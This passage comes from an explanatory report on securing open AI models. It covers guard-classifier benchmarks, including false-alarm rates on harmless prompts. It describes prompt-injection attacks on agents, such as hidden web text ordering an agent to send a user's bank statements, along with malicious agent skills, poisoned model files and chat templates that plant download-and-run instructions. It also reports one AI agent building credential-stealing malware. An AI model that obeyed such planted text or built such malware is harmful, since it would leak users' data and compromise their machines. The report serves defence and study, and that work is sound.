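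Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to both answers, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes how the company trained it to follow the question. The team wrote sets of similar policies and had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a closely related one. A guard that had only learned to recognise unpleasant text would fail on such pairs.

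This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard's accuracy can also vary widely between tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter guard, which judges the behaviour of agents under written policies, was right 89% of the time on one test but only 72% on DynaBench, a set of user-defined policies that Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DynaGuard*. A deployer who writes a policy therefore needs to test how the guard applies it, and many small deployers will not know how to do this.

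### Which open guards work best

Most published comparisons of safety guards come from organisations whose own guard is in the test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is an exception. It tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts. Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 84% of the harmful texts, more than any other guard. Llama Guard 4, which is three times its size, caught 33%, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 25%.

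Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. When Harsh and colleagues counted controversial texts as unsafe, it ranked first, but it did so by flagging many texts, including about 46% of the harmless ones. When they counted controversial texts as safe, its precision rose from 69% to 89%, but it caught only 47% of the harmful texts and fell to tenth place.

The test's definition of harm is also unusual. About 85% of the texts came from a collection that an automated tool had scored for toxicity, and a high score for swearing was enough for a text to be labelled harmful. This probably explains part of gpt-oss-safeguard's result, since the model caught 9% of the profanity but 61% of the texts about suicide and self-harm. It did much better in two tests from November 2026.

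One of these was by the chip company Exstill. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared their own guards with four public ones on 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. They scored detection by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives their results for three of the public guards.

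| | Qwen3Guard (4B) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, English prompts | 89.9 | 86.3 | 75.8 |
| F1, prompts in the other five languages | 88.3 | 83.4 | 56.3 |
| F1, English replies | 83.7 | 80.8 | 68.1 |
| F1, replies in the other five languages | 82.5 | 79.0 | 60.1 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, PHTest | 23.8% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, OR-Bench's hardest 1,000 | 82.2% | 90.5% | 10.6% |

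PHTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The two guards that detect harm best also flag the most of these prompts, including nearly all of the hardest ones. A hospital's ordinary traffic may closely resemble these prompts. Qwen3Guard's F1 scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers counted its "controversial" label in whichever way gave the better result on each benchmark, while a deployer has to choose one way in advance.

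In the other November test, Ovalle and colleagues introduced Iris Content Guard and compared it with seven open models on 7,533 English requests and replies. They allowed each model to flag at most 5% of the harmless items. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and 93.2% of the harmful replies. The next best results were 66.1% for requests and 65.7% for replies. The larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 45.2% and 65.6%, though it applied its own policy while the other models applied Reflection's.

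The limit on false alarms changed the ranking considerably. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that Ovalle and colleagues prompted to act as a guard, nearly matched Iris on F1 for requests at its normal setting, but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. Models that reason before they answer tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. A deployer who wants to tune a filter should therefore check the spread of its scores as well as its accuracy.

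Reflection designed both Iris and the main test, and AI judges labelled the test's replies. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged an F1 of 81.6 and Shieldstral 81.9, so Iris's lead on requests depends partly on whose definition of harm the test uses.

These results make Qwen3Guard the best-supported choice in late 2026 for a multilingual service, if the service can tolerate false alarms. Iris looks stronger for English text, especially for replies. Llama Guard 4 does poorly at detection in both tests that include it. Even a leading guard makes many mistakes on realistic traffic. If 1% of requests are harmful and Iris performs as it did under the 5% limit, only about 14% of its flags will be correct.

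### Other languages and determined attackers

The five languages in Exstill's test are all widely spoken, and guards may do worse in others. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its own guard caught 95% of the harmful prompts in one Russian set. On XSafety, another safety test, the 35 guards generally did badly. Four of them flagged at least 95% of the harmless items, and one of these scored 96.0 despite flagging every one. The best score among the other 31 was 67.5. A deployer who saw only the score might choose a filter that blocks everything.

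Guards can also fail on openly harmful requests. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the forbidden requests in the StrongREJECT set, while the next four guards in their ranking caught all of them. Google's ShieldGemma has trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound similar. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set ShieldGemma's threshold so that it would flag 1% of harmless prompts. The guard caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary requests, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded harmful. WildGuard, an open guard of similar size, caught at least 97.5% in every combination of harmful and harmless prompts.

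Attackers who can adjust their approach are harder to stop. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a 2025 study in which such attackers got past twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of these defences had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers can practise on their own copy of an open guard, while a closed service can hide its filters and devote more resources to them. Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%. It estimates that a later version adds only about 1%.

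### Delay and memory

A filter makes the user wait. In the test that included ShieldGemma, guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a worst case of 73 milliseconds for its own small guard and 486 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. A short delay before the reply begins may not matter much, but a deployer who shows a long reply as the model writes it has to check it repeatedly. Checking the reply in larger chunks requires fewer checks, but then the user either waits longer or may read harmful text before the guard has checked it.

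Guards that reason take even longer. In Reflection's test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest setting and caught 66.1% of the harmful requests under the 5% limit. At its lowest setting, it wrote an average of 146 tokens and caught 40.6%, though the two runs also used different software builds.

Large companies reduce the computation that safety filtering requires by having a small, fast classifier check every message and send only suspicious ones to a stronger model. OpenAI uses this method for subjects such as biology and self-harm, and says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the total computation in some of its recent launches.

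The home user has much less to spend on hardware. Shieldstral runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and TechInformed reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard does too. But if the guard fills the card, the main model has to run elsewhere. Iris needs a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Open weights let deployers add a probe, a small program that filters requests with less computation. While the model is answering, the probe reads its internal activity and estimates whether the request is harmful. *Harmful Intent* puts the extra delay at about 4 milliseconds, because the main model has already done most of the calculation. Customers who rent a model through an API normally cannot add a probe because they cannot see the model's internal activity. However, each model needs its own probe, and Google DeepMind found that its probes did not significantly reduce the success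 of attackers who adapt.

### What the tools lack

The Columbia Convening mapped the available safety tools by type of harm and by stage of work, from preparing data to monitoring a finished system. Its proceedings, updated in April 2025, list many gaps:

- Thirteen of the 20 content filters in the survey worked only in English, and most handled only text.
- Filters for child abuse images compared files with databases of known images, so they missed new and AI-generated ones.
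- The map listed no filter at all for bias and discrimination.
- Few tools could monitor a system's safety once people were using it.

Filters can also be biased. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. Researchers later found that it rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A deployer with an open guard can test it for such biases on local examples and retrain it to correct them.

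Developers told the Convening that they wanted to adjust thresholds, write their own policies, make exceptions and know why a filter had blocked something. Guards released since then meet several of these requests. Participants also asked for a "cookbook" to help people choose and test filters, because a small team can easily download a guard without knowing whether it suits their service. Filters designed for conversations are of limited use for agents, because actions that look harmless individually can add up to harm, so the deployer has to limit what the agent may do.

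### Anyone can delete the filter

Whoever runs an open model can delete its filters, so filters cannot stop that person from misusing it. This is the main objection to relying on them.

A home user who installs a filter to keep scams or abusive text away from her family has no reason to delete it. Pupils cannot delete their school's filter, though they may well try to get round it. In both cases, the filter works only if the deployer turns it on.

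Neither case covers a stranger who runs a private copy of a model to harm other people. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences at the point of attack to stop this kind of misuse. An email scanner, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, even if the sender has removed every safeguard from the model. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, although this would not reach someone running a model on their own computer.

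Defences at the point of attack are much weaker against sexual images of real people made without their consent. A website can remove such an image, but people may already have seen and copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge that open models add substantially to this risk, but little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. They also accept that these defences place a large burden on the rest of society, since people who never chose to use AI have to check whether an image or a voice is real.

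## The case for limiting what an AI agent can do on its user's machine

A person can ignore a harmful answer from a chatbot, but a fooled agent may act before its user notices anything wrong.

Security engineers tend to assume that someone will eventually fool an agent's model, however well its developer trained it, so they try to limit the damage a fooled model can do. They put the limits in ordinary software around the model, such as the operating system and the program that runs the agent's tools. When that software is open, the user can read the limits and change them.

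### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text, with no reliable way to distinguish the parts it should obey. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with databases, where programmers prevent a similar attack by sending commands and data through separate channels.

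Suppose the home user gives her agent her latest electricity bill and asks it to find a cheaper tariff. One comparison site contains hidden text instructing AI assistants to attach the customer's recent bank statements to the enquiry form. The agent can do this because it has permission to open files and submit forms.

An attacker can get hostile text past a filter that looks for instructions by rewording it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences in simulated tasks such as banking, messaging and booking travel. They gave an attacking model six rounds to rewrite a hostile text, and told it only how often each version had worked. PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injections, stopped every standard attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Even when nobody was attacking, PIGuard and a similar filter cut the number of tasks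 the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Vague requests are riskier than precise ones. With no defence, the standard attack on the same model succeeded 88% of the time when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a file or web page contained, such as the tasks on a to-do list. It succeeded 64% and 43% of the time for two more precise kinds of request. A hostile entry in a to-do list only has to look like another task, so a filter has little to detect.

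### Three permissions that are dangerous together

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current job requires. Some kinds of access are much more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent can leak secrets if it can read private data, read text that a stranger may have written, and send data out. Security researchers call this the "lethal trifecta".

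The home user's agent has all three permissions. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, but each removal costs her something different.

| Permission removed | Protection gained | Use lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private files and email | A fooled agent has no secrets to send | It cannot do her accounts or answer her letters |
| Reading untrusted text | Strangers have no way to give it orders | It cannot research anything online or read incoming email |
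| Sending data out | A fooled agent can read her statements but cannot pass them on | It can draft a message or a payment but cannot send it |

Cutting off an agent's access to files or its ability to send data leaves other harms possible. A fooled agent that can't reach the user's files can still post messages in her name, and one that can't send data can still delete her documents or give her false advice.

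The permissions are also harder to separate than they look in the table. An inbox is private and full of text from strangers, so an agent that reads email already has two of the three. Even requesting a web page sends data out, because the address can carry information. To prevent this, she would have to limit the agent to a list of sites she trusts.

She could instead run two agents, one with her files but no internet connection and one with the internet but no files. For the electricity tariff, she would copy the few relevant numbers from her bill into the second agent herself. This is safe because she decides what passes between them, but it is tedious and removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

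### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox enforces such limits by running the agent or its scripts in a closed-off part of the computer. The user might let the agent read one folder, write to another and connect to three websites. The operating system controls which folders the agent can open, so nothing written in an email can change that access.

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. If the job requires sending email, an agent that has been tricked can send the wrong email. Li and colleagues add that strict isolation doesn't suit tools that need broad access, such as a document processor that works on files all over the disk. Sandboxing is also often optional. They report that the same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's API but with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code offers isolation as a setting.

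The agent's settings need protection too. Many agents read a file of standing instructions when they start, and an agent that is tricked into editing this file may change its own behaviour in every later session. Users can make such files read-only and require confirmation for any change. The software that enforces the limits can also have bugs. In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, since repaired, that let a malicious project folder run commands before the program asked the user whether to trust the folder.

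An agent that uses approval prompts stops before an action and asks the user whether to go ahead. This works well for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new recipient. But if the agent also asks before opening each file, users see dozens of harmless requests and get used to clicking "yes". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, call this consent fatigue.

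A single broad approval doesn't protect users well either. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato showed that a skill advertised as a picture converter could download and run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The user's one approval of the skill covered everything it did afterwards. A sensible arrangement is to let a sandbox enforce routine limits silently and save prompts for a few serious actions, with the recipient and amount clearly shown.

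### CaMeL: separating the plan from the reading

Some designs try to keep all three permissions while preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions written as code. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, explains the original design. If the home user asks her agent to pay this month's electricity bill, CaMeL works roughly as follows:

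1. A planning model reads her request but none of her email. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes all the calls to tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the two values. It cannot use tools or give instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
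5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a policy, which allows or denies the call.

The first three steps follow an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison. They stop a hostile email from adding an action. An instruction in the email to forward her bank statements has no effect, because the program has no line for forwarding anything. But a hostile email could still supply a criminal's account number, and the program would send the payment there. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this. For example, a policy might allow payments only to accounts on her list of payees.

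CaMeL's policies are written in Python, so users who can program can inspect and change them. Other users depend on someone else to write good ones. A policy can be too loose and let the false account number through, or too strict and block the real bill. CaMeL also cannot ensure that the quarantined model reads the email correctly, so hostile text in it may still produce a misleading summary.

### What CaMeL costs, and its successors

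*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than several older defences and reduced the number of completed tasks comparatively modestly. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but they found a much larger drop in completed tasks. On four of the five models in their main results, the drop was larger than with any other defence, including the two filters that cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

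The choice of models may explain part of the difference, because all five were small and inexpensive, and CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program before seeing any of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the performance loss from CaMeL will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. For now, the loss is a problem for someone who runs a compressed model at home.

Some requests don't suit the design, whichever model is used. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't write the program without reading the list, which may contain hostile instructions. Two other systems, Progent and DRIFT, often respond to such requests by allowing only actions that read data, which is safe but leaves the tasks undone.

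The table shows how some of the alternatives performed against rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The losses are for ordinary use, with nobody attacking.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
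| Progent | Limits tool calls to those that fit the request | 7.7% | At most 7 percentage points |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

Progent appears to offer the best trade-off in the table. ROPE, a 2026 system, also lowered scores by at most 7 points on the models tested. Like CaMeL, it tracks where information comes from, and it accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if the value traces back to the user. Ma and several of the same colleagues developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Both systems kept the success rate of attacks at or below 11%, even for vague requests.

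CaMeLoT also extends CaMeL, adding temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to teams of agents, where a hostile database entry may fool one agent and then reach a second through the first agent's report.

### Skills inherit the agent's access

Anyone can write a skill, and anyone who downloads it can read and change it. That makes skills a good test of whether people can extend an open system safely.

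To install a skill, the user copies its folder of instructions and scripts to where the agent looks for skills. The skill can then use any access the agent has. CaMeL's separation of trusted and untrusted text doesn't solve this problem, because the user has installed the skill's instructions as trusted text. A malicious skill for the home user's accounts could include an instruction to send her statements to an attacker.

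Criminals are already targeting people who use AI agents. In early February 2026, investigators attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, to 12 accounts. The attackers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish there. Li and colleagues report that another malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations in July. It stole passwords and access keys, mostly from software developers.

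### What the audits counted

Several teams have tried to measure how common bad skills are. Their results range from 0.16% to 26.1%, mainly because they counted different things.

| Audit | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
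| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Suspicious or malicious, as judged by a scanner | 5.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill and reviewing it | 0.16% |

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, even if its author is honest. The accounts skill would be vulnerable if it always downloaded the newest version of a helper program, because an attacker might take over that program later. A suspicious skill does something that a scanner or reviewer cannot easily explain, such as sending usage data to an unfamiliar address. A malicious skill is one whose author meant to do harm.

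Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They searched for risky patterns with fixed rules and small classifiers, then had a language model judge the candidates. When they checked 200 skills by hand, 86.7% of the skills their system had flagged were vulnerable under their definition, and the system had caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. They estimate the true share of vulnerable skills at between 23% and 30%.

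Their broad definition covers malware, careless programming and features that could be dangerous. In a smaller sample that they sorted by type, the most common problem was the one in the accounts example, a helper program with no fixed version. Only 5.2% of the full set had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent.

The 13.4% figure comes from Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Snyk. They scanned ClawHub and the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. They counted signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download as a critical issue. They checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious, but didn't have time to check them all, so the true number is probably higher. None of the top 100 on skills.sh had a critical issue.

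*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 skills from ClawHub, and more than 90% of the popular ones failed. This is a reason not to treat download counts as evidence of safety, but an audit strict enough to fail so many skills gives users little help in choosing one. The paper's more useful point is that two skills can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, for instance when one reads web pages and the other runs commands.

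### How many flags are false alarms

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, a code-sharing site, to find out how far scanners can be trusted. The marketplace scanners they compared flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills each examined. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of these, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

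The team then checked the repository, or project folder, behind each skill in a sample that two scanners had both rated as serious risks. A skill that reads login keys may look alarming by itself but make sense in a project for managing servers. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this check.

The other 99.5% were not necessarily safe, because the check shows only whether a skill fits its project. An attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. They also had to leave out ClawHub, where Snyk found its 76 malicious skills, because skills there have no linked repository. Two reviewers examined 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A skill can fit its project and still be vulnerable, so the result does not contradict the 26.1% figure,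 but it does show that a scanner's flags are not a count of malware.

The strongest evidence that some skills are malicious comes from running them. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked out 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380 and ran them in sandboxes containing fake passwords and keys. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 cases that needed explaining and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, more than half of them from a single source. The marketplaces removed all 157.

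This figure is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and many skills contained code that did not run in that time. The researchers also examined a tenth of the unconfirmed skills by hand, and 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in the whole group. They did not run the skills that had matched none of their patterns. Even so, confirmed malware seems to be a small fraction of what these two marketplaces listed, though the fraction seems to have been larger on ClawHub than on the other.

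### Honest skills with too much access

Most of the risk may come from skills whose authors mean no harm. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and recorded what each could do and whether it looked hostile. About 70% had at least one powerful ability, such as running commands, changing files or using the network. One in ten combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

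Among the skills with the greatest potential for harm, four in five showed no sign of malicious intent. The researchers read 140 apparently harmless skills in full and found no threat that the scanner had missed. Several of the researchers work for the company that built the scanner, and no outsider has checked the results, but they are consistent with Snyk's finding that 17.7% of skills on ClawHub fetch content from third parties. A skill written only to compare electricity tariffs can still deliver a malicious web page to an agent that has its user's bank statements.

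Removing malware therefore solves only part of the problem. Home users also need to know what a skill can access and be able to limit that access.

### What protection costs in openness

An open registry lets anyone share a skill without permission. Skills.sh works much like this, listing skills stored on GitHub and adding new ones when people download them with its software. Users have to judge each skill for themselves. If an author changes their GitHub name, a stranger may be able to register the old one and put a different skill at the address the registry still lists. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills with this weakness on skills.sh and a second marketplace, and reserved the account names so that attackers couldn't take them.

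ClawHub stores the skills itself, which largely prevents such takeovers, and it also scans them. Users can still install a skill that carries a warning, but if a registry blocks flagged skills, whoever runs the scanner decides what people can share there. One of ClawHub's scanners flagged 41.9% of the skills it checked, so automatic blocking would shut out many honest authors. People who write security tools would be affected most, because their work often resembles an attack. Checking each skill's repository as well could reduce false alarms for about one US cent per skill, but only for skills that have one.

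A stricter registry can review everything before publication. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on that ran on the plugin provider's servers and could perform only the operations its author had listed. Li and colleagues rate plugins as far safer by design than skills. But plugins couldn't describe a complex procedure, only programmers could write them, and few people used them. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024.

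Permission declarations are much less of a burden. The author lists the permissions a skill needs, the agent's software blocks everything else, and the user can grant more. Phones already work in a similar way. Authors have some extra work, but nobody needs a registry's approval, and users can still read, change and share the skill.

The skill format has a field that resembles a permission list but does not work as one. At least one major agent stops asking before it uses a listed tool, while every unlisted tool remains available. Another program ignores the field. Of 6,061 skills that Pandey and colleagues could check, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Skill authors have no way to declare that a skill uses passwords or keys. The researchers suggest that marketplaces or independent assessors could work out a skill's abilities from its files and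 publish them, so that users need not rely on the author's word.

Approval could also apply to one exact version of a skill, so that neither its author nor a thief could change it unnoticed. A publisher's signature offers a related check, but *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) points out that a signature cannot show how a model will interpret the skill's instructions. Asking users to approve every update would bring back the fatigue problem, so Li and colleagues suggest asking only after substantial changes.

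Neither measure covers material that a skill fetches from elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill through a community review and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files were harmless and never changed, and every scanner cleared the skill. But the files sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled and later changed. A limit enforced by the agent's software would still have worked, because an agent with no access to private files cannot leak them, whatever instructions the page contains.

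## The case for checking model files where they are shared

Limits on an agent come too late if the model file is malware. The program that loads the file usually has all of its user's access to the computer, so the file can do its damage before the agent starts.

Home users can do little to examine a file of several gigabytes, but a model hub can scan it once and warn everyone who later downloads it. Because a few popular models get so many of the downloads, careful checks on those alone would protect a large share of users. People stay free to publish, and nobody has to limit the models' knowledge or abilities.

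Hubs already scan models on a large scale. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. As with the audits of skills, these figures are not counts of malware.

### Why loading a model file can run code

To share a model, a developer saves it as a file from which another computer can rebuild it. Some file formats store only data, such as the weights and their names. Pickle, a general-purpose Python format, stores instructions, which an interpreter follows one by one when a program loads the file. The instructions can fetch software already on the computer, run it, or change something in memory. Honest developers need such instructions to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use them to run any command.

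Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. *PickleBall* (2025) points out that even when publishers convert a model to a safer format, they often leave the pickle copy online for older software.

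A restricted loader reduces the risk by following only instructions on an approved list. But the loader introduced in *PickleBall* blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in the paper's own evaluation because they used instructions that were not on the list.

A scanner reads the instructions without running them and reports anything risky. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files that Qin and colleagues collected. This was a hard sample because Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the files. The other 21 were all the files in the study that it had labelled "unsafe", and the researchers counted every one as a false alarm.

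DITTO, the team's own scanner, also checks what a file does with each piece of software it fetches. It caught all 92 malicious files in the team's test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The team built both the scanner and the test, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, even this error rate would give a hub about 70 false alarms for each real attack. PickleScan's rate would give it about 2,500.

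A scanner can also miss instructions that the loading program runs if the two look for them in different parts of the file.

### Safetensors, and the code that comes with a model

The safetensors format removes this risk without any scanning. A safetensors file begins with a table that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor, or block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights themselves. The loading program copies them into memory and runs no code from the file. It also rejects the file if the tensors listed in the table don't fill the rest of it exactly, which leaves no room for hidden data. Users can still inspect, change and share every weight.

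Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model with a new design may need software that the standard libraries lack, so its publisher can add Python code to the repository. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. A user who turns it on is running a stranger's program, even if the weights are stored in a safe format.

Attackers used this setting in a campaign that began in September 2026. The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's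 scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed what the Python code did. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. The number of infected computers is unknown because one person or program can download a file many times.

In November 2026, the security company JFrog described another case, in which an AI agent built the malicious models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys. The agent then tested the model on its own machine, and the malware sent the agent's keys to a public page. The fake model carried the malware in both pickle files and Python code. Recent versions of PyTorch, the main software library for building models, block such pickle files by default but not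 Python code that the user has agreed to run. Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Automation could make such attacks much easier to repeat under new names, so a hub that only reacts to reports may fall behind.

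### When the safeguard itself has a flaw

Some users never turned on trust_remote_code and were still at risk. On 27 July 2026, the security firm Zafran published details of three serious flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library that people use mainly to run image models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. Any difference between the two could let code through:

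- The check overlooked a file with one particular name, which the loading step then ran.
- The library fetched information from the hub twice, and checked only what it received the first time. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could add code after the check.
- A group of related flaws included one that skipped the check entirely when the user loaded a copy already on the computer.

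Hugging Face had fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The fix protected only people who installed the new version, and the library had about seven million downloads a month. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models.

A hub could scan for repositories that exploit a known flaw of this kind, but the 0.3-second attack would be hard to catch because the attacker could restore the harmless version immediately afterwards. Users can protect themselves by updating the library and downloading a specific version of a repository instead of the newest one.

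### Chat templates and the Malspark scan

The home user's compressed model is probably a GGUF file, the usual format for running language models on ordinary computers. GGUF stores data and, unlike pickle, cannot run commands. But it includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

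On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. These five models amount to about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories.

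Two of the five, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer attached after the weights. Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything there, so the attached program did nothing by itself. The template made the model begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user copied and ran it. The other three models targeted agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The home user's agent could follow that instruction only if she had allowed it to run commands.

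Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag these files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In one of the Mir2k files, compression had removed every pattern an antivirus program might recognise. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, can find an attached program without recognising it, because the file's table shows where the weights should end.

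The five models are not a count of everything malicious on Hugging Face. The table shows which threats a scan like this can find.

| Threat | Can the scan find it? |
|---|---|
| A program attached after the weights | Yes, even if compressed |
| Hostile instructions in a chat template | Often, though harmless-looking wording may escape notice |
| Malicious Python code beside the model | No, this needs a code scanner |
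| Data hidden in the last digits of the weights | No |
| Harmful behaviour that the model has learned | No |
| A change made after the scan | Only if someone scans again |

Mir2k's changes show why hubs need to rescan models when their files change. The account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added dangerous ones on the 26th. A hub that scanned templates only when a model was first uploaded would have missed the dangerous ones. Anyone who kept the earlier version would have had the spying program on disk but no command to start it.

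Hugging Face disabled all five repositories after the report, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The home user can run gguf-radar on her own file. The tool can also rebuild a GGUF file without the extra material, leaving the weights unchanged. For an unfamiliar model, she can tell her software to use a template she trusts instead of the one in the file.

### Hashes and signatures

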